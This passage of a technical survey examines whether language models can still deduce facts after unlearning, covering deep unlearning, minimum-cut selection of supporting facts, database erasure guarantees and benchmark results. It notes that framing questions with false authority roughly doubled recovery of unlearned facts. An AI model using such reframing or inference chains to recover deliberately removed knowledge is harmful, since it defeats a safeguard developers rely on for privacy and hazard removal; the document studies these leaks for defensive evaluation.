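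If the developer moves the question about Wyatt's father to the retain view, the program has to delete the husband fact instead. If the developer also moves the question about Camila's husband there, no solution exists, and the solver can prove it. The developer then has to give up one of the protected answers or leave the target deducible.

To set up the program, the developer needs a complete list of witnesses for every answer in every view. Makhija and Gatterbauer assume this list is available. That is reasonable for a database, where running the query without dropping any columns produces the list in polynomial time, but a language model provides no such list.

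A gap in the list would cause a different error depending on whether the missing route leads to the target or to an adjacent answer. Suppose the model also stores the facts that Wyatt's sister Nora has the same two parents as he does and that Camila is Nora's mother. If the developer's list omits this route to the target, the solver will report that the target is gone while the model can still deduce it. If the list omits a second route to an adjacent answer, the solver will count that answer as lost when it would survive, and may reject the least damaging deletion.

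## Can a model deduce a fact after it has been removed?

Removing a fact from a language model often leaves other facts that imply it. Wu and colleagues defined a stricter kind of removal, called deep unlearning, which also requires that nobody can deduce the fact from those that remain.

### Everything that follows from the facts

Wu and colleagues write each fact as a triple. For example, (Camila, husband, Xavier) means that Camila's husband is Xavier. They connect the facts with rules such as

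(X, husband, Z) and (Y, father, Z) → (X, child, Y)

If Camila's husband is Wyatt's father, this rule makes Wyatt Camila's child. It ignores stepchildren.

Let K be the set of facts the model knows and R the set of rules. The deductive closure, Ω(K, R), contains every fact in K and every fact that can be derived from K by applying the rules any number of times. Suppose an unlearning method removes a set of facts U. The method has deeply unlearned the target fact k if k is not in Ω(K \ U, R). If it has removed k but k is still in Ω(K \ U, R), the unlearning is superficial.

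This is deletion propagation with a recursive query, because the rules can apply to their own conclusions, as in Datalog. The source is K, the query is the set of rules, and the view is the closure. A minimal deep unlearning set is a minimal deletion.

The choir's source and view held different kinds of facts, but in a language model the same fact can be both stored and deducible. The target is stored, so it is one of its own witnesses and every deletion has to include it. Deleting some other stored fact may have no effect, because the remaining facts may still imply the deleted one.

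### Four ways to forget Wyatt

Suppose the model knows six facts about the family:

- Wyatt is Camila's child (the target).
- Camila's husband is Xavier.
- Wyatt's father is Xavier.
- Wyatt's sister is Nora.
- Nora's mother is Camila.
- Nora's father is Xavier.

Besides the husband rule, this example needs two more of Wu and colleagues' rules. If Camila is Nora's mother, then Nora is Camila's child. If Nora is Camila's child and Wyatt's sister, then Wyatt is Camila's child too.

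The target has four witnesses, one of which is the target itself. A second combines Camila's husband with Wyatt's father, and a third combines Wyatt's sister with Nora's mother. The longest combines Camila's husband, Nora's father and Wyatt's sister. It takes two steps, the first to deduce that Nora is Camila's child and the second to link Camila to Wyatt.

There are four minimal deep unlearning sets:

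| Facts removed along with the target | Other stored facts lost | Other deducible facts lost |
|---|---|---|
| Camila's husband, Wyatt's sister | 2 | 0 |
| Wyatt's father, Wyatt's sister | 2 | 0 |
| Camila's husband, Nora's mother | 2 | 1 |
| Wyatt's father, Nora's mother, Nora's father | 3 | 1 |

In the last two rows, a user can no longer deduce that Nora is Camila's child. The model never stored this fact, but a user could work it out before the deletion.

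### Scoring an unlearning method

Wu and colleagues use two measures. Let U be the facts a method removed and U\* a minimal deep unlearning set.

- **Recall** is the largest value of |U ∩ U\*| / |U\*| over all the minimal sets. It is the share of the best-matching minimal set that the method removed.
- **Accuracy** is the share of the stored facts outside that best-matching set that the model still knows.

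A method that removes only the target and the fact about Camila's husband has removed two of the three facts in the table's first set. Its recall is 2/3 and its accuracy is 1, but anyone can still deduce the target through Nora.

Recall reaches 1 exactly when the target is deeply unlearned, because any set of removals that blocks every deduction must contain a minimal set. A recall of 0.8 therefore means the target can still be deduced. Accuracy covers only stored facts, so losing the deducible fact about Nora wouldn't lower it.

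To compute recall exactly, Wu and colleagues would need to find the best-matching minimal set, which they note can be NP-hard. They instead generate many minimal sets at random and use the best match among those:

1. Put the target on a list of facts to block.
2. Take a fact from the list and find every way the rules can produce it. For each way that is still open, pick one of the facts it needs at random, mark it for removal and add it to the list.
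3. Repeat until the list is empty, then discard any marked facts that the model never stored.
4. Prune the remaining marked facts, restoring any that the deletion doesn't need.

In the example, the algorithm might block the husband route by marking Wyatt's father, and the sister route by marking the deducible fact that Nora is Camila's child. It then has to block both ways of deducing that Nora is Camila's child. If it does so by marking Camila's husband and Nora's mother, it no longer needs to remove the fact about Wyatt's father, so the last step restores that fact. The result is the set in the table's third row.

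For more than half of the facts in the benchmark, this procedure found between 6 and 17 minimal sets. Missing a set can lower the measured recall but never raise it, so a method may be somewhat closer to deep unlearning than its score suggests.

### The first test of deep unlearning

Wu and colleagues built a benchmark, EDU-RELAT, around 100 invented people. It has 400 facts about their family relationships, 300 about their birth years, birthplaces and jobs, and 48 rules for deducing family relationships. They invented the people because it is hard to tell whether a model knows a given real fact, and because real knowledge bases have too many gaps. One knowledge base, for instance, listed a country as another's neighbour but not the other way round.

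The printed rules appear to contain mistakes. Ten of them deduce that one person is another's child, but the husband rule is not among them. Read literally, two of the ten would count a son-in-law or daughter-in-law as a child. These two are probably misprints of rules that deduce that one spouse's child is also the other's. If the benchmark's code has the same mistakes, it compares some removals with the wrong minimal sets.

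The researchers trained four models on all 700 facts. They then tried to remove 55 family facts one at a time, starting again from the trained model for each. They used gradient ascent and three other methods. Negative preference optimization (NPO) makes the target less likely than it was in the original model, while limiting how far the model drifts. The task vector method trains a copy of the model further on the target, then moves the original's parameters in the opposite direction. Who's Harry Potter also trains such a copy, then makes the original less likely to produce the words that the extra training made more likely.

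Each method has a setting that controls how aggressively it removes the target. The table shows the average accuracy when recall was at least 0.8.

| Model | Gradient ascent | NPO | Task vector | Who's Harry Potter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.13 |
| Phi-1.5 | 0.62 | 0.41 | 0.56 | 0.21 |
| Llama2-7b | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.07 |
| Llama3-8b | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.63 | 0.19 |

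No method reached 0.8 on both measures with any model. Even in the best result, 0.77, removing one target made the model lose roughly 160 of about 700 facts that it should have kept. Gradient ascent could remove the target alone without much loss of accuracy, so the damage came from trying to remove its supporting facts as well. For some targets, a minimal set has more than ten facts.

The damage was again greatest for adjacent knowledge. When gradient ascent reached a recall of 0.8 on the two Llama models, they kept more than 80% of the biographical facts but only about 60% of the family facts.

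These results are now mainly of historical interest. GPT2-XL dates from 2019 and the other models from 2023 and 2024, and none has more than eight billion parameters. The test was also difficult because the researchers gave the methods only the target, not the facts that support it. With no way to distinguish the supporting facts from their neighbours, a method could remove them only by damaging whatever was near the target. The experiment shows that deep unlearning doesn't happen by itself, but it doesn't measure how much damage deep unlearning would do if a developer chose which supporting facts to remove.

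Newer models have the same weakness. Wang and colleagues' minimum-cut method does choose supporting facts, but they also tried removing only the targets from Gemma4-31B, a 2026 model. They scored the result from 0 (the supporting paths kept their full strength) to 1 (every path was broken). Five unlearning methods scored between 0.11 and 0.57.

### Who does the deducing?

Wu and colleagues asked their models about one fact at a time and applied the rules themselves. Their test therefore shows what a person could deduce after getting the supporting facts from the model, but not whether the model would make the same deduction if asked about Wyatt.

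The difference matters less for reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer and so can recall the supporting facts and combine them in a single reply. *REDaCT* (2026) therefore defines unlearning for reasoning models as removing the influence of the forget set from both the written reasoning and the final answer. A model that works out the target in its reasoning but omits it from the answer would not meet this definition.

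A user can also supply some of the facts. If Camila's marriage is public knowledge, removing it from the model does little good, because the user can mention it in the question and the model can add that Xavier is Wyatt's father. The minimal sets in the family example don't account for how hard each fact is to find elsewhere. A developer choosing between them would do better to remove the facts that users can't easily find.

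### From rules to evidence

Fixed rules work for an invented family, but much real inference is less certain. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (Wei, Niu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of removing from a model the fact that a certain person runs a company. The model may still contain the facts that this person oversees the company's operations, attends its board meetings and signs its executive decisions. None of these facts proves that the person is the chief executive, but together they make it likely.

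Wei and colleagues attach a confidence level to each fact in the model and use a second model to judge how strongly the facts support the target. Their test has four steps:

1. Start with the target's subject and look up related people, places and organizations in YAGO3-10, a public knowledge base with over a million facts.
2. Ask the unlearned model whether each possible connection is true, with the options "yes", "no" and "unknown". Keep the connection if the model answers "yes" with enough confidence.
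3. Repeat from the newly connected items, up to a chain of three facts, and keep only the facts that lie on a path from the target's subject to its object.
4. Give these facts and their confidence levels to OpenAI's o4-mini, which uses them alone to rate from 0 to 5 how strongly they support the target.

They measure confidence by entropy. If the model gives the three options probabilities *p*<sub>1</sub>, *p*<sub>2</sub> and *p*<sub>3</sub>, the entropy is

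H = −(*p*<sub>1</sub> log<sub>2</sub> *p*<sub>1</sub> + *p*<sub>2</sub> log<sub>2</sub> *p*<sub>2</sub> + *p*<sub>3</sub> log<sub>2</sub> *p*<sub>3</sub>)

The entropy is 0 when the model assigns all the probability to one option and about 1.58 when all three options are equally likely. The test keeps facts with an entropy of at most 1, the value when the probability is split evenly between two options.

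One fact targeted for removal was that B+H Architects created Brookfield Place, a building in Toronto. Unlearning raised the fact's entropy from 0.25 to 1.13, so it seemed to be gone when the model was tested on it directly. But the model still produced two related facts, that the firm is known for Brookfield Office Properties (entropy 0.51) and that this company owns Brookfield Place (entropy 0.44). From these two facts, o4-mini could infer the target.

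These facts wouldn't be a witness in a database, because an architect can be known for working with a property company without having designed every building the company owns. The judge's rating measures how good a guess someone could make.

### How much ordinary tests overestimate forgetting

Wei and colleagues removed 200 facts from each of two models with five methods. They trained either all of a model's parameters or a small set of added ones, and presented the targets either as sentences or as multiple-choice questions. This gave 40 combinations. For each one, they calculated the average of

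(rating before unlearning − rating after unlearning) / rating before unlearning

A score of 1 means the judge can no longer infer the targets at all, and 0 means unlearning made no difference. The researchers compared this score with a direct test, in which the judge saw only the target and the model's confidence in it.

The score was lower with the supporting facts than on the direct test in all 40 combinations. The drop was at least 20% in 33 of them and more than 30% in 27. Some of these percentages reflect small absolute drops, because the direct score was below 0.1 in 12 combinations, where the method had barely removed the targets.

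The combinations with high direct scores are more informative. The table lists four of them, with the share of 2,000 nearby facts on which the model's answer stayed the same. NegGrad+ combines gradient ascent on the forget set with ordinary training on the retain set. SCRUB pushes the model away from its original behaviour on the forget set and keeps it close to that behaviour on the retain set.

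| Model, method and form of the targets | Direct test | With supporting facts | Nearby answers unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, NPO (added parameters), questions | 0.69 | 0.59 | 94% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, NegGrad+, sentences | 0.70 | 0.53 | 85% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, SCRUB, questions | 0.96 | 0.94 | 61% |
| Llama 3 8B, SCRUB, questions | 0.96 | 0.66 | 15% |

SCRUB on Qwen2.5 passed both tests but also changed the model's answers on more than a third of the nearby facts. Wei and colleagues found that the two scores tended to be closer when a method did a lot of damage, because the damage also destroyed supporting facts. A small difference between the scores is therefore not a good sign on its own. SCRUB on Llama 3 shows that heavy damage doesn't guarantee deep forgetting.

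The results depend on the judge, so Wei and colleagues compared its ratings on 50 targets with those of three PhD students and found a strong correlation. The students had often missed a connection among 50 to 100 facts when the judge's rating was much higher than theirs, and the judge had usually missed a deduction that took several steps when its rating was much lower.

Unlearning also appeared more effective when the researchers required more confidence before passing a fact to the judge, which excluded facts the model was unsure about. The test can also miss routes to the removed fact that rely on facts outside YAGO3-10, since all the candidate facts come from there. Both omissions would make forgetting look more complete than it is.

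### Which facts leak?

In a database, a fact with many witnesses takes more work to remove. To see whether something similar is true of language models, *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers* (Shah, Hu and Le, 2025, revised 2026) tested whether a fact's entanglement, or how closely it is connected to the model's other knowledge, predicts whether it leaks after unlearning.

They used two subjects, the Harry Potter books and US senators from 2000 to 2010. For each subject, they drew a graph that links people, places and things that the source text mentions together. They then scored each question by the names in it:

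score = the sum over names *n* of (times the question mentions *n*) × 0.85<sup>*d*(*n*)</sup>

Here *d*(*n*) is the number of links from *n* to the nearest central figure. A question that mentions Harry and a minor character two links away, once each, would score 1 + 0.85<sup>2</sup>, or about 1.72.

The researchers tested four models with 2.7 to 13 billion parameters. They used a version of Who's Harry Potter that trains the model to give generic answers, and a version of gradient ascent with a penalty for changing other outputs. The table gives the correlation between a question's score and whether the model answered it correctly.

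| Model | Correlation between entanglement and recall |
|---|---|
| Before unlearning | +0.39 to +0.51 |
| After Who's Harry Potter | +0.16 to +0.33 |
| After gradient ascent with the penalty | −0.14 to −0.25 |

After unlearning with Who's Harry Potter, the model was still more likely to recall well-connected facts than other facts, as the database analogy suggests. After gradient ascent, it was less likely to recall them, for both subjects and all four models. Shah and colleagues think this happens because well-connected facts share parameters with many other facts in the forget set, so each time gradient ascent is applied to one of those facts, it also damages the shared parameters.

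Deleting a tuple from a database does not affect its neighbours in this way, so the number of routes to a fact can't by itself predict how well the fact survives unlearning. The forget set here also covered a whole subject, whereas Wu and colleagues removed one fact at a time, so a well-connected fact had fewer chances to be damaged by the unlearning of other facts.

Shah and colleagues also rewrote questions to raise or lower their entanglement scores without changing their meaning. With Who's Harry Potter, raising the scores of low-entanglement questions increased recall from 11% to 69%. With gradient ascent, the same change reduced recall from 13% to 4%. They consider this evidence that entanglement causes leaks. It is better evidence that a question's wording affects what leaks, because rewriting a question doesn't change the stored fact, and the names added to the question may act as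 hints.

The wording of a question can make a large difference to whether a model recalls a removed fact. After gradient ascent, Llama 3.1 8B answered 16% of the plain Harry Potter questions correctly. When the user claimed authority, for instance by posing as a Hogwarts records official, it answered 33% correctly. A test with only plain questions would have missed about half of what the model could still recall.

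Finally, the researchers trained simple statistical models to predict which questions a language model would answer correctly. The best one reached an AUC of 0.834 on questions not used to train it. Given one question that recovered a fact and one that didn't, it would rank the first as more likely to recover a fact about 83% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

That figure overstates how well entanglement alone predicts leaks. The predictor also used the unlearning method, the model's size, the subject and the question's framing. Its test data included answers from before unlearning, and it is easy to predict that a model will recall more before unlearning than after. It also worked less well on a subject it had not been trained on. A developer could use such a predictor to decide which facts to check most carefully, but not to certify that a fact is gone.

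### No more than before

Database researchers also worry about deduction, because privacy laws don't define what it means to erase data. *Meaningful Data Erasure in the Presence of Dependencies* (Chakraborty, Kaminsky and colleagues, 2025) proposes that after a value is erased, people should be able to infer no more about it than they could before it was stored.

They give the example of Alice, whose record has a city and an area code. The database has a rule that anyone in Irvine has the area code 714 or 949. Suppose Alice enters her area code, 949, later adds that she lives in Irvine, and then asks the database owner to erase the area code. Her city still narrows it down to two possibilities. Nobody could have inferred this when she entered the code, so the owner must erase the city as well. But if she entered the city first, the inference was already possible when she added the code, and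 the owner can keep the city.

Let dep(*c*, D) be the set of dependencies through which someone could infer the value *c* from database D, including chains of several dependencies. Every dependency that remains after erasure must have been in dep(*c*, D) when *c* was inserted.

This guarantee differs from deep unlearning in two ways. Deep unlearning would always require removing the fact about either Camila's husband or Wyatt's father along with the target, while the database guarantee lets both facts stay if they were in the database before the target. The database guarantee also covers partial clues, such as one that leaves two possible area codes. Deep unlearning would allow that clue because it blocks only a complete deduction of the target.

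Chakraborty and colleagues prove that finding the smallest set of extra deletions is NP-hard, but they can find it quickly when the dependencies don't form cycles. Accounting for insertion order can save a great deal of data. In a test on Twitter data, erasing a value required an average of 0.29 further deletions, compared with 321 for a method that ignored the order and broke every dependency. On tax records, where all of a person's data had arrived at once, order made no difference, and both methods deleted about four further values.

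A language model has no comparable record of when it learned each fact. The closest equivalent is to retrain the model without the unwanted data, which is the ideal for privacy. But a model retrained without the target could still learn who Camila's husband and Wyatt's father are and deduce the target from those facts, so even perfect retraining can fail the test for deep unlearning.

The right standard depends on why the developer wants to remove the fact. If a person has withdrawn their data, it is reasonable to require only that the model reveal no more than it would if it had been trained without that data. For hazardous knowledge, it makes little difference whether the model learned an answer directly or can deduce it from other facts. Deep unlearning is therefore better suited to hazardous knowledge, but it may require removing harmless facts that could be kept under the retraining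 standard.

All of these tests can consider only the routes they know about. Wu and colleagues use 48 rules, and Wei and colleagues use connections from one knowledge base. Chakraborty, Mehrotra and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Aware & Privacy-Preserving Deletion in Databases*, suggest making this limit explicit:

total leak ≤ leak through known dependencies + leak through unknown ones

The deletion method controls the leak through known dependencies. The database owner must either find a limit for the leak through unknown ones or report it as a remaining risk. The paper also argues that dependencies should have weights, because a system that treats each one as either certain or absent has to delete too much or ignore weak clues that could add up to a strong one. Wei and colleagues' results with low-confidence facts suggest that the same is true of language models.

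A guarantee that was sound at the time of deletion can later fail, because new records may strengthen a dependency that was once too weak to matter. Chakraborty and colleagues therefore want database owners to keep checking after the deletion. A developer who continues to train a model after unlearning has the same problem, because a single new fact could complete a chain of inference that the unlearning had broken.

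## Can supporting facts be chosen so that less is lost?

Wu and colleagues gave the unlearning method only a target, but Wang and colleagues also choose in advance which supporting facts to remove. Their method, DUMIC (Deep Unlearning via Minimum Inferential Cuts), released in September 2026, searches a model for supporting paths, discards the false ones and picks a small set of facts whose removal breaks the remaining paths. An ordinary unlearning method, such as gradient ascent, then removes those facts along with the target.

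### Finding the paths

A database query can list its own witnesses, but a developer has to search a language model for them. Suppose the target is that Ron and Ginny Weasley are siblings. DUMIC starts from Ron and works towards Ginny:

1. Ask the model for facts about Ron, and collect every name in its answers.
2. Add names that the model had in its intermediate calculations but left out of its answers. The Jacobian lens, a technique that translates those calculations into words, supplies these names.
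3. For each name, ask the model whether Ron is related to it and how. If the model gives a relation, such as Ron's father being Arthur, add that fact to the path.
4. Repeat from each new name, up to a maximum path length. At the last step, check only for a direct link to Ginny.

A path from Ron to Ginny may show only that they attend the same school, not that they are siblings. Wang and colleagues therefore use another language model to judge whether the facts on each path together support the target. They also turn each remaining fact into a multiple-choice question and keep the fact only if the model undergoing unlearning picks the right answer with enough confidence.

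The lens found many false paths, but it also found paths for targets that previously had none. On Gemma4-31B, it raised the number of candidate paths for 100 targets from 1,018 to 2,632. Only about a third of the extra candidates survived the filters, but the share of targets with at least one surviving path rose from 76% to 93%. On Qwen3.5-27B, that share rose from 91% to 96%.

For the remaining targets, DUMIC had nothing to cut. But Wang and colleagues found valid paths for every target when they instead searched a reference graph of the Harry Potter books. On Gemma, that search found about twice as many valid paths as DUMIC.

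### Choosing what to cut

DUMIC merges the surviving paths into one graph, in which people, places and things are points and facts are links. A path can follow a fact in either direction, so the facts that Arthur is Ron's father and Ginny's father connect Ron to Ginny. Each link's weight is the model's confidence in that fact. A minimum-cut algorithm then finds the set of links with the lowest total weight whose removal disconnects the target fact's subject from its object.

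Take the family of Camila, Xavier, Wyatt and Nora again, with the target that Wyatt is Camila's child. Suppose the model has these levels of confidence in the supporting facts:

| Fact | Link | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Camila's husband is Xavier | Camila–Xavier | 0.6 |
| Wyatt's father is Xavier | Xavier–Wyatt | 0.9 |
| Wyatt's sister is Nora | Nora–Wyatt | 0.7 |
| Nora's mother is Camila | Camila–Nora | 0.8 |
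| Nora's father is Xavier | Xavier–Nora | 0.9 |

Xavier and Nora can each end up on Camila's side of the cut or on Wyatt's, which gives four options:

| Facts removed along with the target | Total weight | Other deducible facts lost |
|---|---|---|
| Camila's husband, Nora's mother | 1.4 | 1 |
| Wyatt's father, Wyatt's sister | 1.6 | 0 |
| Camila's husband, Wyatt's sister, Nora's father | 2.2 | 0 |
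| Wyatt's father, Nora's mother, Nora's father | 2.6 | 1 |

DUMIC would choose the cut with weight 1.4, even though the cut with weight 1.6 loses no other deducible fact. In database terms, the choice depends only on a weighted source side effect, not on the view side effect.

The weights probably make little difference, so DUMIC comes close to just counting deletions. Wang and colleagues consider entropy limits of up to 1 for the confidence filter, and a fact that passes such a filter has a confidence of at least 0.5. All the weights therefore lie between 0.5 and 1, so the chosen cut can contain at most twice as many facts as the smallest one.

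### How much the cut saved

To build the reference graph, Wang and colleagues used GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to extract 4,122 relations from the seven Harry Potter books. For each of the two models, they chose as targets the 100 facts that the model knew and that had the most supporting paths in this graph, about 30 each on average. They then compared three forget sets:

- the 100 targets alone
- the targets and every supporting fact that DUMIC found (616 facts for Qwen and 639 for Gemma)
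- the targets and the cut (236 facts for Qwen and 232 for Gemma)

They unlearned each set with gradient ascent, NPO, versions of both that also train on a retain set, and SimNPO, an NPO variant that doesn't need the original model for comparison.

The forgetting score covers the supporting paths in the reference graph. A path scores 1 if the unlearned model gets any fact in the path wrong or answers "unknown". Otherwise, its score is the relative drop in the model's confidence in the path's weakest fact. Each table cell gives the forgetting score, then local retention, which is the share of answers about nearby facts that stayed the same.

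| Model and method | Targets alone | All supporting facts | Cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, gradient ascent | 0.799 / 0.885 | 0.963 / 0.707 | 0.926 / 0.745 |
| Qwen, NPO | 0.794 / 0.889 | 0.965 / 0.647 | 0.926 / 0.777 |
| Qwen, SimNPO | 0.806 / 0.854 | 0.946 / 0.652 | 0.905 / 0.780 |
| Qwen, gradient ascent with retain set | 0.839 / 0.873 | 0.937 / 0.742 | 0.936 / 0.781 |
| Qwen, NPO with retain set | 0.555 / 0.948 | 0.947 / 0.613 | 0.883 / 0.891 |
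| Gemma, gradient ascent | 0.552 / 0.888 | 1.000 / 0.000 | 0.690 / 0.905 |
| Gemma, NPO | 0.568 / 0.897 | 1.000 / 0.000 | 0.700 / 0.900 |
| Gemma, SimNPO | 0.419 / 0.898 | 0.809 / 0.790 | 0.687 / 0.905 |
| Gemma, gradient ascent with retain set | 0.107 / 0.976 | 0.208 / 0.940 | 0.491 / 0.948 |
| Gemma, NPO with retain set | 0.387 / 0.926 | 0.999 / 0.196 | 0.583 / 0.844 |

The trade-off is clearest in the last row, where removing every supporting fact raised forgetting from 0.387 to 0.999 but lowered local retention from 0.926 to 0.196. The cut kept local retention at 0.844 but produced only about a third as much additional forgetting. It did much better on Qwen, raising forgetting from 0.555 to 0.883 while lowering local retention by only 0.057.

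In two of the Gemma rows, removing all the supporting facts broke the model. Its local retention and its accuracy on a set of reasoning tasks both fell to zero after one pass through the training data. A broken model gets a perfect forgetting score because it can't answer questions about the supporting facts either.

The cut also did damage that local retention doesn't measure. When gradient ascent was used with a retain set, about 95% of Gemma's nearby answers stayed the same, but its reasoning accuracy fell from 0.814 to 0.590.

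A model can get a high forgetting score without having deeply unlearned the targets, because one intact path is enough to deduce a target. With about 32 paths per target on Qwen, a score of 0.926 could leave two paths intact for every target.

The score also counts some collateral damage as success. Four of the five methods scored about 0.8 on Qwen when asked to remove only the targets. Part of that score may come from targets that support other targets, but the rest comes from damage to facts the methods were not asked to remove.

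### How far the benefit extends

A larger forget set also means more training, which could itself deepen forgetting. Wang and colleagues checked this on Qwen by enlarging the set of targets to 236 facts, the same size as the cut's forget set. With all five methods, the cut still scored higher on forgetting, by 0.033 to 0.167, but lower on local retention, by 0.033 to 0.112. Choosing supporting facts therefore deepened forgetting but also removed more nearby knowledge.

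None of their experiments compares the cut with another equally small set of supporting facts, so it is unclear how much of the cut's advantage over removing everything comes from choosing the right facts and how much comes from removing fewer.

Stopping earlier might have saved some nearby knowledge. On Qwen, most of the forgetting happened in the first two or three passes through the training data. Over all five passes, local retention under gradient ascent fell from about 0.92 to 0.74.

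Results were weaker when Wang and colleagues trained only a small set of added parameters. NPO with a retain set had given the best balance on Qwen, but in this setting it scored −0.051 with the cut, which means the supporting paths became slightly stronger on average. Gradient ascent scored 0.789, but reasoning accuracy fell from 0.900 to 0.622.

Forgetting also declined as the number of targets grew. The average score on Qwen was 0.99 for 50 targets, 0.92 for 100 and 0.73 for 200. SimNPO's score fell the most, from 0.996 to 0.485. If the first 100 targets kept their average score when Wang and colleagues added 100 more, the new ones averaged about 0.54. They suggest that DUMIC may have found a smaller share of the supporting paths for the added targets. This is a serious limitation for removing hazardous knowledge, since a whole field could contain far more than 200 targets.

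### Choosing for all targets together

DUMIC finds a separate cut for each target and combines them, which can remove far more than necessary. Suppose ten singers live on Mill Lane, and a developer wants a model to forget which town each of them lives in. The model has a confidence of 0.6 in each singer's street and 0.7 in the fact that Mill Lane is in Ashford. For any one singer, the lowest-weight cut removes the fact about their street. Combining the ten cuts removes ten facts with a total weight of 6, but removing just the fact that Mill Lane is in Ashford, which has a weight of 0.7, would break all ten paths.

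*Improved Hardness for Cut, Interdiction, and Firefighter Problems* (Lee, 2016) studies this problem in networks with one-way links. Combining separate minimum cuts for *k* pairs of points removes at most *k* times as many links as the smallest cut that separates every pair. Lee proved that, for any fixed *k* of at least 2, guaranteeing a smaller multiple is NP-hard if the Unique Games Conjecture is true. The conjecture is unproved, but many results on the hardness of approximation rely on it. Lee's result concerns the worst case, so a developer could still look for shared facts like the one about Mill Lane.

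### Cutting connections that prove nothing

Wang and colleagues define a successful cut as one that removes at least one fact from every valid supporting path. Their algorithm breaks every connection in the merged graph, including any false paths created by merging the valid ones.

The family graph has three valid paths and one false one. The false path goes from Camila to her daughter Nora, then to Nora's father Xavier, then to Xavier's son Wyatt. The path doesn't prove that Wyatt is Camila's child, since Xavier might have had him with someone else. Filtering out the false path doesn't help, because each of its links also belongs to a valid path.

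Removing the facts about Camila's husband and Wyatt's sister would break all three valid paths with a total weight of only 1.3, and no other deducible fact would be lost. But it would leave the false path intact, so DUMIC chooses the cut with a weight of 1.4, which loses a deducible fact.

The excess can be much larger. Suppose ten facts link the subject to a third person and ten more link that person to the object. Disconnecting the subject from the object then takes ten deletions, but two would be enough if every valid path uses at least one of two particular facts.

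Breaking only the valid paths is harder to compute. Suppose there are four people in a row, with several facts linking each person to the next, and a list of which three-fact paths are valid. Finding the fewest facts to delete is then the same as the choir's problem of cancelling every planned rehearsal by removing the fewest singers, pianists or rooms. Each valid path is a planned rehearsal, and its first fact is the singer, its second the pianist and its third the room. Freire and colleagues proved that the choir's problem is NP-hard, so breaking a list of valid paths can be NP-hard even when no path has more than three facts.

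Jansen (2015), in *On Structural Parameterizations of Hitting Set*, studies a version that removes points instead of links. A greedy method solves it when the graph is a tree (a connected graph with no loops). But the problem is NP-complete even for some graphs in which removing two points would eliminate every loop.

The difficulty comes from having to distinguish valid paths from false ones. If every path of up to three links counts as valid, there is an efficient exact method for networks with two-way links, and Lee credits this method to Mahjoub and McCormick. If paths of four links also count, the problem is NP-hard in general, a result that *Parameterized complexity of length-bounded cuts and multi-cuts* (2015) attributes to Itai and colleagues.

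A minimum cut avoids this difficulty, but the time it saves may not matter. On Qwen, the search took an average of 80 seconds per target and found about 20 valid paths. Makhija and Gatterbauer's integer programs handled databases with millions of witnesses, so a solver could probably find the best way to break 20 paths almost immediately. The solver could also minimize the number of lost answers instead of the total weight of the deleted facts, if the developer also listed the witnesses for those answers.

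Another option is to build the graph as Amarilli and colleagues do, by combining the database with a diagram of the permitted patterns. One person can then appear at several points in the graph, depending on which links led there. This keeps apart some paths that DUMIC would join, but the developer would need to know which relations can follow each other in a valid deduction.

There is still a case for cutting every connection. The path through Nora makes it likely that Wyatt is Camila's child, even though it doesn't prove it. Cutting every connection also breaks any valid path that the search missed, as long as all of that path's facts are in the graph.

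### Missing paths and other kinds of inference

A cut can't break a path that uses facts missing from the graph. Some facts are missing because the confidence filter drops those the model is unsure of, and Wei and colleagues found that such facts can still help someone infer a target.

Other gaps arise because DUMIC judges each path separately. Suppose the fact to be removed is that Ben is the choir's treasurer. The model knows that the treasurer sings bass and lives on Mill Lane, and that Ben does both. One path links Ben to the treasurer through the bass section, and another through Mill Lane. If the choir has three basses and ten members on Mill Lane, neither path alone identifies Ben, so the judge could reasonably reject both. But if Ben is the only bass on Mill Lane, the two paths together identify him as the treasurer.

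A person could also work out the answer by elimination, from the facts that the treasurer is Ana, Ben or Carla and that it is neither Ana nor Carla. An integer program could handle both kinds of inference once someone had found the sets of facts that support them, because it accepts any set of facts as a witness, whether or not they form a path.

In *Leak-Resistant Unlearning*, Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested how much such inferences matter. They wrote questions with six logical structures, including chains, elimination and combining several conditions, and measured the relative fall in accuracy after unlearning. With gradient ascent, NPO and the task vector method, accuracy fell less on elimination questions than on chains for all three models. On Qwen3-32B, for example, NPO reduced accuracy by 66% on chains but only 16% on elimination.

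This pattern did not hold for every method. On Llama 3.1 8B, RMU reduced accuracy by 33% on chains and 81% on elimination. An elimination question may also narrow the possible answers, which would make the correct one easier to guess. Qian and colleagues didn't test DUMIC, but their results suggest that a method can score well on chains while leaving other routes to the target open.

### Protecting the neighbours instead

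*GONE* (Dahal, Balasubramaniam and Xiong, 2026) takes almost the opposite approach. Its method, NEDS, picks ten facts closely related to each target and trains the model to keep them while NPO removes the target. On Llama 3 8B, the unlearned model failed every direct question about the targets and every question that required several steps to reach them. With NPO alone, it failed 64% of the direct questions and 41% of the multi-step ones.

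The effect on other knowledge differed between models. Dahal and colleagues measured it on facts about the same subjects that had no short path to the removed answers. NEDS scored higher than NPO on Mistral 7B (0.839 against 0.717) but lower on Llama (0.698 against 0.938).

NEDS may protect some of the facts that DUMIC would remove. Suppose the model keeps the facts that Camila's husband is Xavier and that Xavier is Wyatt's father. It may fail a question that combines them, but a user can ask for each fact separately and make the deduction. A developer could avoid this conflict by first choosing which supporting facts to remove, then training the model to keep only the remaining neighbours.

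## Why does unlearning harm unrelated knowledge, and does separating it in training help?

Even a developer who chose the best possible set of facts to remove would probably lose others too. Facts share parameters, so unlearning can damage facts that have no deductive link to the target.

### How an update spreads

Let θ stand for the model's parameters, L<sub>A</sub> for its loss on the text to forget and L<sub>B</sub> for its loss on some harmless text. The gradient ∇L<sub>A</sub> has one number for each parameter, which is the rate at which L<sub>A</sub> rises as that parameter increases. Each step of gradient ascent adds η∇L<sub>A</sub> to θ, where η is a small positive number. This changes the loss on the harmless text by approximately

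η (∇L<sub>A</sub> · ∇L<sub>B</sub>)

where the dot means multiplying the two gradients parameter by parameter and adding up the results.

If the two texts depend on different parameters, every product is zero and the harmless text is unaffected. If the same parameter changes make both texts harder to predict, unlearning the hazardous text also raises the loss on the harmless one. The formula uses only the texts' gradients, not their meaning.

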